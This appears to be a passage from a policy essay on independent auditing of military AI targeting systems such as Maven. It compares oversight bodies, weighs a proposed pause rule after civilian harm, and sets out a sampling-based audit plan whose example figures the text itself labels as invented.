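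The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, has the strongest power relevant to a fusion platform. In 2022, after a complaint from a digital-rights group, it ordered the country's intelligence services to delete five large datasets. A targeting auditor with a similar power could order a command to withdraw an unreliable data source. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner found in 2019 that MI5 had been storing intercepted data unlawfully, and demanded more assurance than usual before approving new warrants. The public learned of the unlawful storage only through a lawsuit. Canada's review agency, NSIRA, has the widest remit of the three, covering national-security work in any department, including defence. It has examined a military counter-intelligence unit, but it can only recommend changes.

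Private evaluators often have the best technical staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre, supplied analysts to the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) and managed its test data. Hegseth ended that support when he reorganised the office, and DOT&E's staff then had trouble accessing the data for about two months. GAO has asked whether the Pentagon should keep such data in its own repository. An auditor that pays for outside help from a budget the audited department controls risks losing that help in the same way.

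An accident board investigates a single event and all its causes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. It also found that the safety driver was looking at a phone and that Uber had managed the risks poorly. A board for wrong strikes would need the same freedom to examine software, people and management together. The officer who investigated the Minab strike came from outside Central Command but was still in the military.

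Outside monitors such as Airwars have no access to classified records, but they have witnesses, photographs and local reporting that the military may never have collected. Airwars' work on the death in Al Qaim revealed that the military could not say whether AI had been involved. Monitors can find harm that an official list omits but cannot reconstruct what the software showed its users.

| Body | Access to targeting files | Main skill | Independence | Power to halt use | Publication |
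|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E | Test data for listed programmes | Designing tests | Secretary can cut its staff | None once software is in service | Public reports until 2026 |
| Inspectors general | Broad, but the secretary can block it | Auditing | President can dismiss them | None | Redacted or withheld |
| GAO | Legal right, which agencies may resist | Auditing | Works for Congress | None | Usually public |
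| Intelligence-oversight bodies | Direct access to intelligence services | Intelligence and law | Usually strong | In some countries, over data or warrants | Public reports with secret parts |
| Private evaluators | Set by contract | Software and statistics | Client can end the work | None | Client usually decides |
| Accident board | Good, but only after an accident | Tracing causes | Strong if permanent | None | Usually public |
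| Outside monitors | None | Evidence from the ground | Strong | None | Public |

If an American audit had to start next month, the Pentagon's inspector general would be the most practical choice to lead it, because the office has already had access to Maven. IDA or a similar centre could design the sample, and analysts from an uninvolved command could check the targets. GAO could review the method and report separately to Congress. The defense secretary could still block the inquiry. In the longer run, Congress could remove that weakness by putting GAO in charge and giving it an explicit right to targeting records.

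### Reviewers chosen by the Pentagon and the companies

The Pentagon's own specialists in Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, work for the Chief Digital and AI Office. That office runs the Maven Smart System, so the specialists would fail the first test of independence however many of them there were. In October 2026, GAO found that the office had filled only three of ten authorised posts as of February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

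A council meant to coordinate the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that officials from four parts of the department described problems in that period that collaboration would have helped with. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so even if the office had ten people, each would have had about 38. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* recommends that the office define the council's roles and address its own staffing needs, and the department agreed to both.

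In section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress created a team to carry out a wider assessment. The team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment method and until January 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and Maven has more than 100,000 users. But a function that one unit builds on top of Maven might have 20 users and still rank targets, and the act is unclear about how the team should treat it.

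The larger problem is that the chief digital and AI officer leads the team, so Maven's managers would be judging their own system. Congress also set no minimum level of performance. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, points out that the same act tells the heads of intelligence agencies to evaluate their AI but leaves out the "independent reviewing authority" in guidance from the Biden White House.

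In December 2026 the White House announced that AI companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, but not Palantir. The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

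Some of these companies supply language models for classified networks, so their auditors may produce useful evidence about one layer of a fusion platform. These auditors would have no obvious reason to examine Palantir's rules for matching records, the Pentagon's target database or how long reviewers spend on a file. Each company would also hire its own auditor.

### Objections to an outside audit

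A detector's results for each test condition are worth classifying, because an enemy who learned that it fails on vehicles under netting would hide vehicles that way. The case for withholding the overall share of wrong targets is much weaker, because that figure gives an enemy little to exploit. Someone outside the programme should decide what to classify, because a programme office may wrongly judge that embarrassing results are dangerous to release.

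Auditors can examine targets after commanders have approved them, so no strike has to wait for the audit. Slow audits are still a problem. The inspector general began the civilian-harm evaluation at the end of 2024 and published it in May 2026, and a platform updated weekly would have changed about 70 times in between. A wartime audit therefore needs a standing team that already has its clearances, accounts and data access.

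**Scarce expertise.** The most serious practical objection is that an audit needs the same kind of analysts that a busy command lacks. The plan below would take 15 of them for four weeks. Spending two hours on each target in the Iran campaign would have required 57 reviewers every day, so the audit would be a noticeable burden but not an impossible one. Analysts could come from another theatre or an ally. A command that cannot spare or borrow 15 people for an audit probably cannot review its targets properly either.

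A commander is responsible for a strike, and giving an outsider a vote on each target would make that responsibility less clear. The auditor should therefore have no part in approving targets. If the audit team finds that a target still awaiting attack is a school, it should warn the commander the same day and record the warning, but leave the decision to the commander. The commander can also meet this responsibility better if someone has measured how often targets on the approved list are wrong.

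### A mandatory pause after grave civilian harm

Hudson proposes that Congress go further. Under his "civilian stop rule", credible evidence of grave civilian harm would require suspending the system involved from comparable missions. An independent review of the data and approvals would follow, along with a public explanation of the system's part in the strike. He compares the rule to a software engineering practice in which a team stops releasing new versions once failures exceed an agreed limit. He notes that the Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when concerns arise about its reliability or lawfulness.

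The Minab strike strongly supports a rule of this kind. When the missiles hit the school on the first day, about 12,000 of the campaign's 13,000 strikes were still to come, and planners had drawn many of the targets from the same databases of old records. Pausing strikes on fixed sites with old records for even two days could have exposed similar errors.

But suspending Maven would not have corrected the record. Staff would have gone back to slower tools that read the same database, and might have had less time for checking. A pause should therefore apply to the targets affected by the suspected fault, such as buildings that nobody has observed for five years, whichever software proposed them. If investigators suspected the ranking function instead, the command would switch off that function.

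The rule also has to work at wartime scale. If one strike in 2,000 caused grave harm (an invented rate), a campaign of 340 strikes a day would trigger a pause after about six days of strikes, on average. With a two-week shutdown each time, the system would be off most of the time. That would give commanders a strong motive not to acknowledge harm and an enemy a motive to fake it.

A workable pause would be narrow and short. The auditor, not the command, would decide whether the evidence was credible, using at least two separate sources. The pause would cover one type of target for perhaps 72 hours while staff re-checked the targets still on the list, and it would exempt defence against an attack in progress. A commander could end the pause early by giving written reasons to the auditor and Congress. The audit would continue after the pause ended.

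Congress could reasonably adopt such a rule, but it would not replace routine audits. A pause depends on somebody learning about the harm, and many wrong strikes never become news.

### The audit plan

Here is a plan for a campaign the size of the one in Iran, with 13,000 targets approved and struck. The results are invented.

The auditor copies the complete list of targets from the logs and compares it with strike orders and records of weapons used. If the list has 13,000 targets but forces attacked 13,400 places, the auditor needs an explanation for the missing 400 before continuing, since they may include cases handled in a hurry. If the logs are incomplete or the contract does not give access to them, the auditor reports that as a finding.

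The auditor then draws 300 targets at random by computer. The auditor gives GAO the program and its starting number beforehand to stop anyone from redrawing the sample until it looks favourable.

Cleared analysts re-derive each target, starting with only its coordinates and the date of approval. They do not see the platform's label, score or summary, or the original decision. They can use any source that existed on that date, including ones the platform does not read. They write down what the place was, how sure they are, and what signs of civilian use they found. Two analysts work on each site separately. If their answers differ from each other or from the target folder, a third analyst compares the accounts without knowing which is the original.

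Analysts who know that every site is an approved target will expect to find military sites. The auditor therefore mixes in some ordinary buildings and some sites whose true use is already certain. The sites in this second group also show how often the auditors make mistakes.

A target counts as wrong if the place differed from its description in the folder and the difference would have changed the decision. Mistaking one type of tank for another would not make a target wrong. After the blind stage, the analysts look at later evidence, such as photographs from the ground, and make a second count of wrong targets, because a target can be wrong even if nobody could have known it at the time.

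Suppose 6 of the 300 targets were wrong. The estimated error rate is then 2 percent, with a Wilson interval of about 0.9 to 4.3 percent. Among 13,000 targets, the best estimate is 260 wrong ones, with a range of roughly 120 to 560. If the command had promised an error rate below 1 percent, this result would cast doubt on the promise but not quite refute it.

Quadrupling the sample to 1,200 would halve the width of the range. If that sample contained 24 errors, the range would run from about 175 to 385 wrong targets.

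Two corrections may matter more than the sample size. If the auditors caught only 80 percent of the errors at sites where they knew the truth, the sample probably contains seven or eight errors rather than the six they found, and the estimate rises to 2.5 percent. If they could not establish what was at 30 of the 300 sites, the share of wrong targets in the sample could be anywhere from 2 to 12 percent. The report should give that range, because dropping the 30 sites would hide the cases with the worst evidence.

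Some auditors will want to check a larger share of risky cases, such as urgent targets that came up during operations, which is sensible if they weight the results. Suppose the list has 10,000 planned targets and 3,000 urgent ones, and the auditor checks 150 of each, finding 2 errors among the planned targets and 9 among the urgent ones. The raw error rate is 11 of 300, or 3.7 percent. But urgent targets make up half of the sample and less than a quarter of the list, so weighting each group by its share of the list lowers the rate to 2.4 percent.

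The auditor can estimate how well reviewers catch real errors by taking a second sample, from the nominations they rejected. Suppose reviewers rejected 1,000 nominations, and the auditor re-derives 100 of them and finds that 40 were wrong. That suggests reviewers caught about 400 errors and missed 260, a catch rate of 61 percent. Because both samples are small, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36 percent or as high as 81 percent. The estimate is still a useful check on a seeded-error test because it is based on errors the platform itself made.

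**Missed targets.** The third sample is the hardest to draw, because no list exists of targets that the platform failed to find. Missile launches are a better starting point than random squares of the map, which would mostly be empty fields. Radar and satellites record launches whether or not the platform had found the launcher. If the platform had nominated 70 of 100 launchers before they fired, its recall for that group was 70 percent. Its recall for all launchers would probably be higher, because some of the launchers it found were destroyed before they could fire and so are not in the group.

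The auditor needs to search separately for missed civilians. The auditor can take 50 allegations of civilian harm from outside monitors and check how many the command had recorded. Monitors do not choose cases at random, so these results should not go into the error rate, but they may reveal harm to civilians near correctly identified targets.

Reviewing the 300 approved targets and 100 rejected ones would take about 2,400 hours if two analysts each spent three hours on every site. That is four weeks of eight-hour days for 15 people. The mixed-in buildings, the launches and the allegations would add perhaps another week.

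**Reporting.** The classified report goes to the commander, the defence secretary and the congressional committees on the same day, so none of them can withhold it from the others. It lists every error, the conditions in which errors were common, and each request for access that the command refused. The command gets 15 days to correct facts in the draft.

The auditor also writes the public summary, which gives the number of targets checked, the number wrong, the range, the number of undetermined sites, and how many of the wrong targets were protected places such as schools. In April 2026 Britain's defence ministry released a summary of an independent study of its civilian-harm policy but decided not to publish the study, according to Airwars (2026). Readers of such a summary cannot tell what it leaves out, so for this audit, congressional staff with security clearances could compare the summary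 with the full report and say publicly whether the summary is fair.

Within 60 days, a named official should accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with a date for the work. The auditor draws a new sample after six months. Another 300 targets would show whether the command had fixed particular faults, but probably not whether the error rate had fallen from 2 percent to 1. Each audit would need about 1,800 targets to detect that drop.
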